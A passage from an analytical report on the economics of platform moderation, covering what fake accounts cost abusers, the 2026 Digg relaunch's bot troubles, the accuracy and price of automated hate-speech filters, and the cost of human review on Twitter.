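Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out when this kind of sharing undermines a defence. Suppose a phone number costs K, supports up to m accounts, and every account has a further cost c that its owner cannot share, such as an email address. The cost of g accounts is then

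K × (g/m, rounded up) + g × c

A platform that assumes one number per account would expect an abuser to pay g × (K + c). If c is small and m is five, the abuser actually pays close to a fifth of that.

The researchers applied the model to prices from a study of Google accounts in 2013 and 2014. An abuser could buy a single code for 14 cents or a SIM card for as much as 42 cents. The researchers assumed that each card could verify five accounts, because more than half of the abusive accounts in the Google study shared a number with at least four others. Other costs came to about half a cent per account. At 42 cents a card, sixty accounts would cost $5.38, compared with $8.74 with a separate code for each. At 14 cents a card, the lowest SIM price in the study, they would cost $2.02.

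The next table shows what several changes would cost an abuser with sixty accounts and an honest user with one, at 42 cents per SIM card.

| Change | Extra cost to the abuser | Extra cost to the honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1 cent for each account | 60 cents | 1 cent |
| Make SIM cards 1 cent dearer | 12 cents | None |
| Make single codes 1 cent dearer | None | 1 cent |
| Allow at most four accounts per number | $1.26 | None |
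| Allow at most three accounts per number | $3.36 | None |

Making SIM cards more expensive adds only 12 cents to the abuser's costs because the abuser needs just twelve of them. The abuser doesn't buy single codes, so raising their price hurts only honest users. Limiting each number to three accounts removes the whole advantage of sharing, since a 42-cent card then costs 14 cents per account, the same as a single code.

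In this model, the honest user buys a verification code, but most people verify an account with a phone they already own. More expensive SIM cards would therefore cost them money too, though not when they sign up. The prices are also more than ten years old. The order of the results still seems plausible, because it depends mainly on which costs an abuser can spread over several accounts.

According to the Google study, the market price of Google accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent while abusers relied heavily on free internet phone numbers. It recovered after Google penalised registrations from the providers whose numbers they abused most. Maleki and colleagues caution that the timing does not prove the cause, but the recovery suggests that a platform can raise the price of its own fake accounts without a new law.

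### Sign-up fees

An abuser would have to pay a sign-up fee for every account, so the fee works like the 1-cent charge in the table. A $1 fee would raise the cost of a Meta account from 8 cents to $1.08, more than thirteen times as much. The effect would depend on who was paying.

For a seller of fake reviews who earns 50 cents for each review that stays up, an account that lasts for five reviews costs 1.6 cents per review without the fee and 21.6 cents with it. Leaving aside the tiny cost of writing, the seller breaks even if 3 percent of the reviews survive, but would need 43 percent to survive with the fee. Many such businesses would probably close.

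A government's campaign could afford the fee more easily. Ten million posts from accounts that last 100 posts each require 100,000 accounts, which would cost $108,000 instead of $8,000. Musser estimated that language models save a campaign of that size about $3 million on writing, so the fee would offset only around 3 percent of the saving. The harasser with forty accounts would pay $43.20 instead of $3.20. Some harassers would give up at that price, and others would send all their messages from three or four accounts.

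For most honest users in rich countries $1 is trivial, but paying it takes a card or a payment service. This excludes people who have neither, including many teenagers, and gives the platform a record of who its users are. Some people who could pay will not bother. A platform with a billion users might accept losing a few of them, but a new one needs almost everyone who is curious enough to visit. Maleki and colleagues calculate what identities cost, but their model does not include people who don't join because of the fee. Losing them could easily be the fee's biggest drawback.

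### Limits on accounts

Capping the accounts allowed per phone number raises abusers' costs more than any other change in the table. The cap doesn't affect most people, but it does restrict families who share a phone and people who keep separate accounts for work and private life. The platform also has to record which accounts share a number, which makes it easier to connect someone's anonymous account to their public one.

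Tor, a network that hides where its users are, illustrates how much such a cap can matter. Volunteers run the computers that carry Tor's traffic, and Tor limits how many of them can share one internet address to make it expensive for one person to pose as many. According to Maleki and colleagues, raising the limit from two to eight cut the cost of controlling a quarter of the network's directories for hidden sites by between 8 and 72 percent, depending on the price of an address relative to that of running a computer. These figures also come from a calculation rather than an actual attack.

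Platforms can also restrict what a new account does, for example by allowing it only five posts in its first week. This reduces the number of posts over which an abuser can spread the account's price. If the platform detects and removes an 8-cent account within a week, a five-post limit raises the account cost per post from 0.2 cents, at 40 posts, to 1.6 cents. The limit is useful only with such detection, because an abuser who can leave an account idle for a week without losing it faces little more than a delay.

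The market for older accounts suggests that some abusers prefer to get around such rules by buying accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* found that 30 percent of the accounts on sale dated from before 2020, and attributed the appeal of older accounts to the lower suspicion they attract. Older accounts also usually have more followers, so it is hard to tell how much of their price reflects age.

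Restrictions on new accounts can give honest newcomers a bad first week. Most will not notice a limit of five posts, but someone who joins during a flood to ask for help or pass on warnings will.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Every measure so far lets an abuser come back by paying again. A check that limits each person to one account would change this, because a banned person could not get a second. The price of an account would then depend on how many people were willing to lend their identity.

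Such a check can be expensive to defeat. *SoK* (2023), a review of ways to verify online identities, estimates that a foreign adversary would have to spend between $17.1 million and $17.6 million a month, including rent, wages and forged documents, to get 6,200 false users through in-person checks. That is about $2,800 per user. At Meta's average price, 6,200 verifications by text message would cost about $500.

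The estimate assumes that the adversary must bring in its own staff and fake their identity papers. Paying real people for real accounts is much cheaper. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) studied websites that pay small sums for small online tasks and found campaigns that asked workers to open an account and hand over the password. One asked for 2,300 YouTube accounts. A different person would have registered each account, so all of them would have passed a personhood check. The Moldovans who took about $170 a month to post before the election would also have passed, and they were still using their accounts themselves.

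With a check of this kind, an abuser therefore has to pay a person to cooperate instead of buying a phone number. The price is low where people are poor and their accounts are worth little to them, but it rises if a ban means losing the only account they can ever have. Platforms could strengthen that threat by checking later whether the same person still controls the account.

This check burdens honest users more than the other measures do. They may have to provide a face scan, a fingerprint or a government document, and a leak of such data is harder to repair than the loss of a phone number. People without documents are shut out. A wrongful ban would also be much worse because the user could not open a new account, so the platform would have to take more care over each ban.

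Some designs require less personal information. At a "pseudonym party", which Maleki and colleagues mention, everyone gathers at the same time and leaves with one credential each. The organisers don't need names because nobody can be in two places at once. But people have to travel to the party, and they can sell the credential afterwards.

### Digg

Digg, a site where people submit and vote on links, tried to return in 2026. The people behind the relaunch included its founder, Kevin Rose, and the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. Rose had told The Verge (2026) that AI could take over the "janitorial work" of moderators. The site opened to the public on 14 January, according to *Digg's rapid unravelling reveals the deep cost of bot warfare* (2026). On 13 March its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, announced that it was shutting down and laying off most of its staff.

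Mezzell's letter, Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), puts bots first among the reasons. Spammers noticed within hours that Google still gave weight to links on Digg, so a post could improve their search rankings even if nobody read it. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own and outside firms' tools, but it could no longer trust the votes and comments on the site. At 10 cents each, 50,000 fake accounts would have cost the spammers about $5,000.

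In the same letter, Mezzell admits that Digg underestimated how attached people were to the communities they already had elsewhere. "Network effects aren't just a moat, they're a wall," he wrote, adding that Digg was never going to win a race against the established sites. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) also reported that the company had failed to find a market against its larger rivals.

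The letter does not give the number of real users Digg had, how many returned after a first visit, or what share of votes came from bots. Without these figures, it is impossible to separate the effect of bots from that of a lack of interest. A company would also find it more comfortable to blame bots than a lack of interest. Larger platforms such as Meta's face far more fake accounts and stay open. Digg would probably have struggled even without bots, and they probably made this worse by filling a half-empty site with fake activity just as real people were deciding whether to stay.

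The influence an abuser can buy depends on the size of the site as well as the price of an account. Fifty thousand fake voters would be a tiny share of Facebook's users, but they could decide which links reached the front page of a site with a few hundred thousand visitors. The defences that might have helped were also harder for Digg to use. A $1 fee per account would have raised the spammers' bill from about $5,000 to $55,000, but Digg would also have had to charge the people it was trying to attract from free sites.

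Mezzell described the closure as a restart. A small team was to rebuild the site around a different idea, and Rose was to join full-time in the first week of April.

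## Automated filters: accuracy on subtle content and price per post

The cheapest way to moderate a post is to reuse a decision about an identical one. After a moderator judges an image, video or text, software can compute its hash, a short string that identifies the content, and compare it with the hashes of later uploads. A perceptual hash barely changes when someone crops or compresses a picture, so it also matches near-copies. If a human decision cost 50 cents, judging a post that appeared 10,000 times would cost 0.005 cents per appearance.

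Platforms can also pool their decisions. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs a shared database that by early 2024 held more than 2.3 million hashes, covering 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, according to Kelley and colleagues. That is five or six hashes per item, presumably because altered copies need separate hashes. Judging all 408,000 items once at 50 cents each would cost $204,000, and every platform that uses the database would benefit.

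Duplicate matching works best on material that circulates unchanged. In 2023, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material received a million reports in one day for the first time, because of one viral meme. Staff could cope only because software clustered the copies. Kelley and colleagues describe a fear that generative AI will someday produce as many unique images, leaving no copies to cluster.

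The method has never worked as well for hate and harassment, because people word the same hostility in many ways. If forty accounts send a librarian the same message, one 50-cent decision covers them all, but if a model words each message differently, the platform needs forty decisions, which cost $20. The rewording costs the harasser about a cent.

Software can also group posts by meaning instead of wording, but this is risky. Restaurant reviews that complain about slow service may include both paid fakes and complaints from real customers, so a moderator who identifies one fake learns little about the others. The platform therefore needs a program that judges each freshly worded post separately.

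### The base-rate problem

When abuse is rare, even a good classifier's flags are mostly wrong, as in the earlier invented example of a million posts. Using a measured prevalence would make the estimate more realistic.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had trained native speakers label a representative sample of tweets from one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29 percent were hateful. Suppose a filter catches 80 percent of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Both rates are assumptions, and fairly generous ones. In 100,000 posts, the result would be:

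| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 232 | 58 | 290 |
| Not hateful | 997 | 98,713 | 99,710 |
| Total | 1,229 | 98,771 | 100,000 |

Only 232 of the 1,229 flags are right, a precision of about 19 percent. In general,

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

where the false-positive rate is the share of innocent posts that the filter flags. For half the flags to be right at 80 percent recall, the filter could wrongly flag only 0.23 percent of innocent posts. For nine in ten to be right, it could flag only one innocent post in about 3,900.

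If recall falls to 20 percent on subtle abuse and the false-positive rate stays at 1 percent, the filter finds 58 hateful posts and still flags 997 innocent ones, so precision drops to 5.5 percent. If people check every flag at 50 cents each, the cost of finding one hateful post rises from $2.65 to $9.09.

The same formula explains why filters look better in laboratory tests than on platforms. Test sets often contain about as many hateful texts as harmless ones. On such a set, the filter in the table would have a precision of 99 percent.

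### Hostility that sounds reasonable

The friendly post about separate pool hours is what discourse researchers call soft hate speech. It appeals to values most people share and leaves readers to reach the hostile conclusion themselves. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tests how well filters catch this kind of writing.

The dataset was built from 265,959 posts and comments in six public hate speech datasets, cut to 16,426 by removing near-duplicates and low-quality items. A language model identified the hostile claim in each post and the group it attacked. A search program then worked backwards from the claim to an argument that would lead a reader there without stating it. Trained annotators checked the best results, which left 4,745 items about 28 target groups. Each item has four versions: the original hostile post, the reasoned argument, the same argument with the group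 only hinted at, and a social media post that hints at both the group and the hostility.

The twelve systems tested on these texts were three older classifiers, six general language models given instructions for judging posts, and three small "safety models" trained to spot harmful content. The table shows the average percentage of items each type identified as hateful.

| Type of system | Original post | Reasoned argument | Group hinted at | Hostility hinted at |
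|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers (3) | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Commercial language models (2) | 87.3 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| Open language models (4) | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| Safety models (3) | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| All twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

Older classifiers did worst, probably because they depend heavily on particular words. One caught none of the reasoned arguments. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did best on the last version, but it still caught only 50 percent of those posts, compared with 92 percent of the originals. Specialised training did not reliably help. Meta's LlamaGuard3-1B, a safety model, caught 71 percent of the original posts but only 0.6 percent of the last version.

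These percentages measure only recall. All the items are supposed to be hateful, so a program that flagged everything would score 100 percent. Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, caught 74 percent of the reasoned arguments, more than GPT-5-mini. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure false alarms, so Gemma's higher score could reflect either better detection or a tendency to flag more of everything.

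Some of the items may also be too subtle to count as hateful. When three annotators checked 500 of them, a majority saw a hostile position in 85 percent of the reasoned arguments but in only 64 percent of the last version. A filter that agreed perfectly with these annotators would score about 64 percent on the last version. The filters averaged 21 percent, about a third of that, so most of the drop is real, though it is somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

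The texts seem realistic. The researchers mixed 155 of them with 155 real examples of soft hate from X, and annotators could tell which were which only 57 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

Su and colleagues then tried to find out why the models failed by giving three language models the missing steps of each argument along with the text. With the unstated premise added, the detection rate of Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, on the last version rose from 23 to 92 percent. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. A simpler explanation is that the added premise states the hostility openly. In the paper's own illustration, the premise is that the group harms the community, so adding it makes a subtle post explicit.

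Filters missed the most in two categories, "politics and ideology" and "social class", where hostile arguments are often written as policy proposals. False alarms in these categories could also do platforms the most harm. A filter sensitive enough to catch these posts would probably also flag a lot of ordinary political argument.

### Text from machines and text from people

Most filters learn from posts that people wrote, so hate speech from a language model might escape them because it is unfamiliar. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running eight detectors on 7,838 texts from six language models. Annotators judged 3,641 of the texts hateful.

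Each detector received an F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. TweetHate, an open model, scored highest at 0.864, followed by OpenAI's moderation service at 0.852. Perspective, a widely used Google service, scored 0.821, and the weakest detector scored 0.730.

Becker and colleagues reran the detectors on the same texts for their replication, using their own thresholds and a newer version of OpenAI's service. Both teams also tested human-written posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The table gives the average F1 score of eight detectors for each source of text.

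| Study | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 2025 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Becker and colleagues, 2026 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Every detector in both studies did worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from the older GPT-3.5. Every detector in the replication did even worse on posts written by people, as did seven of the eight in the original study (all but Perspective).

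False alarms explain much of the drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the drop is weaker evidence than it seems that better models write abuse that is harder to catch. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 17 percent of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53 percent of GPT-4's, and Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 82 to 46 percent. The share of texts that were hateful also fell, from about 72 percent for GPT-3.5 to 31 percent for GPT-4, which tends to lower precision. Becker and colleagues could not extend the comparison to newer OpenAI models because those refused to write hate speech.

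The low scores on human posts suggest that machine authorship alone doesn't make posts much harder to filter. Shen and colleagues found that human posts were more varied than the models' texts. A platform worried about subtle abuse should therefore probably focus more on what a post implies than on whether a person or a model wrote it. Both studies also found that detectors miss most hateful texts deliberately altered to evade them.

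A general language model did as well as the specialized classifiers. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label the original study's texts, and its F1 score for hateful texts was 0.865, almost identical to TweetHate's. It caught 92 percent of the hateful texts, and 82 percent of the texts it labeled hateful were in fact hateful.

A detector's errors depend heavily on its threshold, and the threshold that looks best on average can block harmless posts by the people a rule is meant to protect. Becker and colleagues set each detector's threshold to maximize its F1 score, and all but one of the detectors then wrongly flagged many texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts in this group but also flagged 508 harmless ones, such as a statement by someone who was glad to be gay. The problem disappeared when the team reran the analysis on the original study's results.

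The HateBench scores would also be much worse at a realistic prevalence. Perspective's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 22 percent of the harmless texts. If it did the same on a platform where 0.29 percent of posts are hateful, only about one flag in ninety would be right. The true figure is probably better, because every harmless text in the test concerned an identity group, and most posts on a platform do not.

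### Poor judges, useful rankers

Tonneau and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing filters on ordinary tweets. They started from all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted in 24 hours. Three annotators labelled each tweet in a sample of 540,000, following Twitter's rule on hateful conduct. The researchers then picked the best of several classifiers for each of the eight languages, and it was Perspective every time.

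No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. The researchers scored each classifier by average precision, which averages precision over the levels of recall that different thresholds produce and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Perspective scored 0.31 in French, 0.28 in Spanish, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. Scores were lower in English than in several other European languages, although developers have far more English training data.

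Many of the errors were easy to understand. Among the top-scoring 0.5 percent of tweets, 38 percent were merely offensive, meaning rude or aggressive without attacking a protected group. Others quoted hate speech to report or criticise it.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, a definition of hate speech that explicitly included subtle hostility, and asked for a yes or no on each tweet. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but at very low precision. Newer models may do better, but people will still disagree about the right answer. The annotators' agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Models also give different answers from one another. The Annenberg School for Communication describes a large comparison by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, which found AI systems inconsistent in detecting hate speech. A platform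 that changes its model may therefore change which posts it treats as hate speech, even if its written rule stays the same.

A classifier that is too inaccurate to remove posts automatically can still rank them well enough to help reviewers find abuse. Across languages, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent of scores. In a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, the top 3.2 percent is 32,000 tweets and contains about 1,450 of the hateful ones. Only about one in 22 of those 32,000 is hateful, so removing them all would mostly remove tweets that aren't. But a reviewer reading tweets at random would find only one hateful tweet in every 345. At 50 cents a decision, reviewing the top-scoring tweets instead reduces the cost of finding each hateful one from $172 to about $11.

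This is why platforms use scores to rank posts for human review. They can improve the ranking by including reach. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares ten minutes after posting, while the top 11 percent drew 80 percent of the early engagement with hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues therefore multiplied each tweet's score by a measure of its engagement before they simulated how many reviewers a platform would need.

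Ranking probably works less well for subtle abuse. The hateful tweets in the study ranged from calls for murder to milder insults, and the more explicit ones presumably filled most of the top 3.2 percent. The other half of the hateful tweets were further down, where a reviewer would have to read many more harmless posts to find each one. If a classifier scores the pool post no higher than an ordinary remark about swimming, ranking doesn't help reviewers find it. *SoftHateBench* reported only whether a system flagged each text, so it doesn't show how far down a ranked list soft hate would fall.

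### The price of a machine's judgement

*Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the price of the same moderation task on seven language models. The task was to screen messages that people attach to transactions on Ethereum, a public blockchain where nobody can delete them. A 1,000-byte message, roughly a long paragraph, came to between 333 and 420 tokens.

Google's Gemma 3 27B was the cheapest model, at 0.0035 cents per post. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost 0.07 cents and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost 0.13 cents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most expensive at 0.45 cents, about 130 times as much as Gemma, probably because it generates reasoning before it answers. Response times ranged from 0.6 to 13 seconds, which matters much more for live chat than for a platform that publishes posts before checking them.

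Prices have changed since then, so the next table uses prices from the end of 2026 for a 340-token message and a five-token answer. The second-to-last column adds 500 tokens for the platform's rule, and the last column adds another 500 for reasoning. Both token counts are guesses.

| Model | Message and answer | With the rule | With the rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.29 cents | 0.69 cents | 2.7 cents |
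| GPT-6 Luna | 0.004 cents | 0.009 cents | 0.03 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.005 cents | 0.012 cents | 0.03 cents |

The cheapest judgement costs about the same as in 2025, but it now comes from a newer model. Reasoning accounts for most of the price of the most expensive judgements. Becker and colleagues' bill provides a rough check on these prices. They spent about $15 in total to label 16,524 texts with GPT-5-mini and generate some of those texts with OpenAI's models, so each label cost less than 0.1 cents.

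A platform has to check every post, so small differences in price per post matter. Users posted roughly 100 million original tweets in the eight languages of Tonneau's study on the day it covered. At 40 tokens per tweet plus the text of the rule, Luna could check them all for about $5,700 a day, or $2 million a year. Astra with reasoning would cost about $900 million a year, which is about 18% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

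Judging a short post with Luna costs 0.006 cents, about a fifth of the 0.03 cents an abuser pays to write one with the same model without checking drafts. But the platform has to judge innocent posts too. At a prevalence of 0.29 percent, it screens about 345 posts for every hateful one, which costs about 2 cents. It would screen the innocent posts anyway, so each additional abusive post adds only 0.006 cents to the screening bill.

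*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with versions of Gemini, GPT and Llama that can process video, sound and text together. Both were tested on brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers don't want to be associated with. The human reviewers were more accurate but cost about 40 times as much, according to The Register's *Humans make better content cops than AI, but cost 40x more* (2025).

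The comparison favours people on accuracy even though the researchers have ties to Zefr, a company that sells AI brand protection. The ratio of 40 will not hold everywhere. With the text prices above and a human decision at 50 cents, a person costs about 19 times as much as Astra with reasoning and more than 5,000 times as much as Luna without it. Brand safety also differs from enforcing a rule, because an advertiser can avoid a video for any reason, and a mistake costs the video's owner some revenue but doesn't silence anyone.

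### Cheap models first

A strong model is too expensive to run on every post, and a cheap one makes too many mistakes to trust alone, so platforms can use them in sequence. The cheap model scores every post, the strong model examines those with the highest scores, and people judge whatever the strong model flags.

In the earlier example, 2,900 of a million posts are hateful. A small classifier scores all the posts for $10, and the 32,000 with the highest scores (3.2 percent) include half of the hateful ones. The platform could send all 32,000 to human reviewers, or it could have Astra check them first at about 2.5 cents each. This example assumes that Astra flags 80 percent of the hateful posts among them and 20 percent of the others, and that human reviewers always decide correctly. The 20 percent rate is high because these are the innocent posts that most resemble hate speech.

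| After the first filter | Cost of models | Posts people read | Cost of people | Hateful posts found | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read all 32,000 | $10 | 32,000 | $16,000 | 1,450 | $11.04 |
| Astra reads them first | $795 | 7,270 | $3,635 | 1,160 | $3.82 |

The second model costs $785 and saves more than $12,000 in human review, but the platform misses another 290 hateful posts. Running Astra on all one million posts would have cost about $24,500.

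In this arrangement, the later stages never check posts that the first filter clears. If the first filter passes on half of the hateful posts and the second catches 80 percent of those, the system catches 40 percent, however good the reviewers are. The limit is lower for subtle posts. The older classifiers in *SoftHateBench* caught 17 percent of the reasoned arguments, so a platform that used them as its first filter, with the same thresholds, could not catch more than 17 percent of similar posts, no matter how much it spent on the later stages.

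Falling prices offer a way around this. Using Luna as the first filter for short posts would cost about $57 per million, compared with $10 for the small classifier, and the extra $47 is less than the price of a hundred human decisions. In *SoftHateBench*, the language models caught three to four times as many reasoned arguments as the older classifiers. They may also raise more false alarms, and each false alarm costs 2.5 cents at the next stage or 50 cents if it reaches a person. If switching to Luna sent an extra 1 percent of all posts to Astra, the second stage would cost $245 more per million, about five times the $47 added at the first.

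Xiong and colleagues describe the same trade-off for Ethereum. A simple filter on the operator's own computer is fast and cheap, but it misses a lot and handles context poorly. An outside language model interprets messages better, but it is slower and the operator has to pay for every message. The operators in their study have only seconds to assemble each batch of transactions, so delay was a bigger obstacle than price.

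Automated screening also changes which posts human reviewers see. One hate-speech specialist in the workshops that Kelley and colleagues held expected AI to handle the simple cases and leave reviewers with coded remarks that make sense only in context. A manager would then see cheap software removing the worst posts while expensive reviewers spent their time on posts that might be harmless. The specialist feared that the manager would conclude that the reviewers were no longer worth paying for.

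## Human review: staffing, speed and cost per decision

The labour cost of one moderation decision is

hourly wage × reviewers per post / posts each reviewer decides in an hour

The examples so far have mostly used a cost of 50 cents per decision, based on a single reviewer who earns $20 an hour and decides 40 posts an hour. Tonneau and colleagues used the same wage to estimate the cost of reviewing hate speech on Twitter, but they assumed that each reviewer handles 100 tweets an hour and that three people review each tweet independently. A decision then costs $20 × 3 / 100, or 60 cents.

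The wage and the speed both come from published figures. In 2019, Facebook set a minimum of $18 to $22 an hour for its American moderators, depending on the city, and later surveys put average pay at $19 to $28. Paul Barrett, who studied the industry in 2020, reported that moderators review 600 to 800 items a day, or roughly 75 to 100 an hour. Tonneau and colleagues used the faster end of that range because tweets are short. They chose three reviewers per tweet because people often disagree about hate speech, though they acknowledge that large platforms often use only one. The table shows how much these choices change the cost per decision at $20 an hour.

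| Posts per hour | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 cents | 30 cents |
| 100 | 20 cents | 60 cents |
| 40 | 50 cents | $1.50 |
| 20 | $1.00 | $3.00 |

All these figures cover wages alone. Managers, training, offices and software cost extra, and the researchers estimate that covering ordinary annual leave would require about 6 percent more staff.

### Why subtle posts cost more to judge

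At 100 posts an hour, a reviewer has 36 seconds for each. That is usually enough for a post with a slur in it, especially if software highlights the slur. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), some reviewers have a tool that does this and also highlights the names of dangerous organisations. It would highlight nothing in the friendly post about separate pool hours, so the reviewer would have to read the thread, work out what the author was suggesting and compare that with the rule. If this takes three minutes, one opinion costs $1 and three cost $3.

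A slower review can cost less per decision. Suppose forty accounts each send the librarian a polite message about resigning. A reviewer who spends 36 seconds on each message would probably clear them all, at a total cost of $8, or 20 cents a message. A reviewer who spent ten minutes looking into the accounts might find all forty for $3.33, or about 8 cents a message. Managers who measure reviewers by the number of posts they decide in an hour discourage this kind of investigation.

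Disagreement between reviewers raises the cost further. Tonneau's annotators had to sort each tweet as hateful, merely offensive or neutral. Their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50), ranging from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. They had a detailed codebook, and the researchers hid test items in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the batch back if an annotator missed one. Reviewers who must judge 100 items an hour would probably agree less often. Agreement was highest on the most extreme hate speech, so it was presumably lower on the subtle kind.

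A platform can ask two reviewers to judge each post and call in a third if they disagree. Suppose each reviewer is right 90 percent of the time about explicit posts and 70 percent of the time about subtle ones. For explicit posts, the platform needs 2.2 reviewers on average and gets 97 percent of decisions right. For subtle posts, it needs 2.4 reviewers and gets only 78 percent right. To reach 97 percent on subtle posts by majority vote, it would need 21 reviewers. At $1 per review, each decision would cost $21.

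This calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently and that each post has a right answer. Both assumptions may be false for the pool post. If reviewers disagree about what the rule means, adding reviewers makes the decision more predictable but not more correct, and the platform would do better to spend the money clarifying the rule.

### What Twitter removed

Before estimating what more review would cost, Tonneau and colleagues measured how much hate speech Twitter was already removing. They collected 540,000 tweets about ten minutes after people posted them on 21 September 2022, then looked them up again in February 2023. About 80 percent of the hateful ones were still online.

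The missing 20 percent overstates Twitter's moderation, because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Account suspensions, which only the platform can impose, accounted for 8.6 percent of the hateful tweets.

Tweets disappear for many reasons, so the researchers also compared hateful tweets with neutral ones, controlling for factors such as language and whether the author was verified. Hateful tweets were between 0.2 and 2.8 percentage points more likely to be gone, depending on the controls. The difference was 17 points for adult content and 29 for scams.

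This may be partly because scams are easier to detect, since they often contain links or repeated text. That can't be the whole explanation, because tweets that openly called for violence against an ethnic or religious group were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets. Violent tweets are rare, so the study could have missed a small difference, but if Twitter had put the worst posts first, the difference should have been large. Twitter also didn't seem to prioritize tweets with a large audience, since the hateful tweets with the most early engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear.

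Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, in the middle of the five months. Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of the result to the previous management, because its moderation team stayed for about a month after the sale and because leaving out accounts that the new owner restored did not change the figures. That is plausible, though the new management could also have left up tweets that the old one would eventually have removed. Older evidence suggests that low removal rates were normal. An earlier study found that 3.6 percent of hateful English tweets posted in 2020 were gone a month later, and leaked documents indicate that Facebook removed about 5 percent of hateful content in 2021.

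### How many reviewers it would take

The researchers then simulated a platform that ranks tweets by software and has people read from the top. The number of tweets that moderators can judge in a day is

moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviewers per tweet

With an eight-hour day and the assumptions above, each moderator adds about 267 decisions a day, so a thousand could judge 267,000 tweets. That is about a fifth of the German tweets posted on the day of the study, but only about 0.5 percent of the roughly 50 million English ones.

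The simulation chooses which tweets reviewers read by multiplying a classifier's score for hatefulness by the logarithm of one plus the tweet's likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. The logarithm stops a few viral tweets from dominating the list. The outcome, used as a measure of exposure, is the share of engagement with hateful tweets that removal would have prevented.

The researchers used the moderator numbers that the company reported for each language in autumn 2023, and assumed that 31 percent of moderators' work concerned hate speech. That staff would have prevented an average of 24.5 percent of exposure across six languages. Nearly all of the benefit was in English, French and German, with an effect close to zero in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic.

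The next table compares the cost of preventing 80 percent of exposure with the highest fine a relevant law allows. The dollar amounts for English, for French and German together, and for all eight languages are calculated as percentages of Twitter's 2021 revenue.

| Language | Annual cost | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% of revenue ($66 million) | 10% of global turnover (UK Online Safety Act) |
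| German | $21 million | €50 million, or about $52.5 million (Germany's former Network Enforcement Act) |
| French and German | 0.8% of revenue ($41 million) | 6% of global turnover (EU Digital Services Act) |
| All eight | 7.9% of revenue ($400 million) | No single law applies |

The total for all eight languages pays for 21,665 moderator positions. At the wages in the study, English would need about 1,100 and German about 470, so more than nine in ten moderators would work in the other six languages. Arabic and Turkish account for much of the total because the classifier ranks hateful tweets poorly in those languages, so moderators have to read many more tweets to find them.

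The totals also depend heavily on the assumptions about review. With one reviewer per tweet and a rate of 200 tweets an hour, the cost for all eight languages falls to 1.3 percent of revenue. Under the original assumptions, reviewing 80 percent of all hateful tweets, including those that hardly anyone sees, would cost 16.6 percent of revenue, about twice as much as preventing 80 percent of exposure to them.

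### Comparing the cost with the fines

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that much stronger moderation is financially feasible, since it would cost far less than the maximum fines. The gap is wide for the languages that each law mainly concerns, and the English figure even overstates the cost of complying with British law because it covers English tweets worldwide. The cost for all eight languages, 7.9 percent, is above the EU's maximum fine of 6 percent and below Britain's 10 percent, though the difference from Britain's is not statistically significant. But much of that money would go on Arabic and Turkish tweets, which mostly fall outside both laws.

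A company deciding whether to pay for the reviewers has to weigh a definite cost against a possible fine. If not hiring them saves 1.3 percent of revenue a year and the maximum fine is 10 percent, the company comes out ahead unless it expects to be fined the maximum more than about once every eight years. The researchers recognise that a penalty has to be enforced to have an effect. Germany's law was already in force when they collected their tweets, and hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages.

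The comparison does show that a platform has the money to review hate speech in English, which would cost a little over 1 percent of its revenue.

### What happens if the abuse changes

The simulation replays a single day from two months before ChatGPT's release. It assumes that reviewers decide correctly and act before a tweet spreads further, and that abusers don't respond. The last assumption is the most doubtful now that abusers can have a model rewrite their posts.

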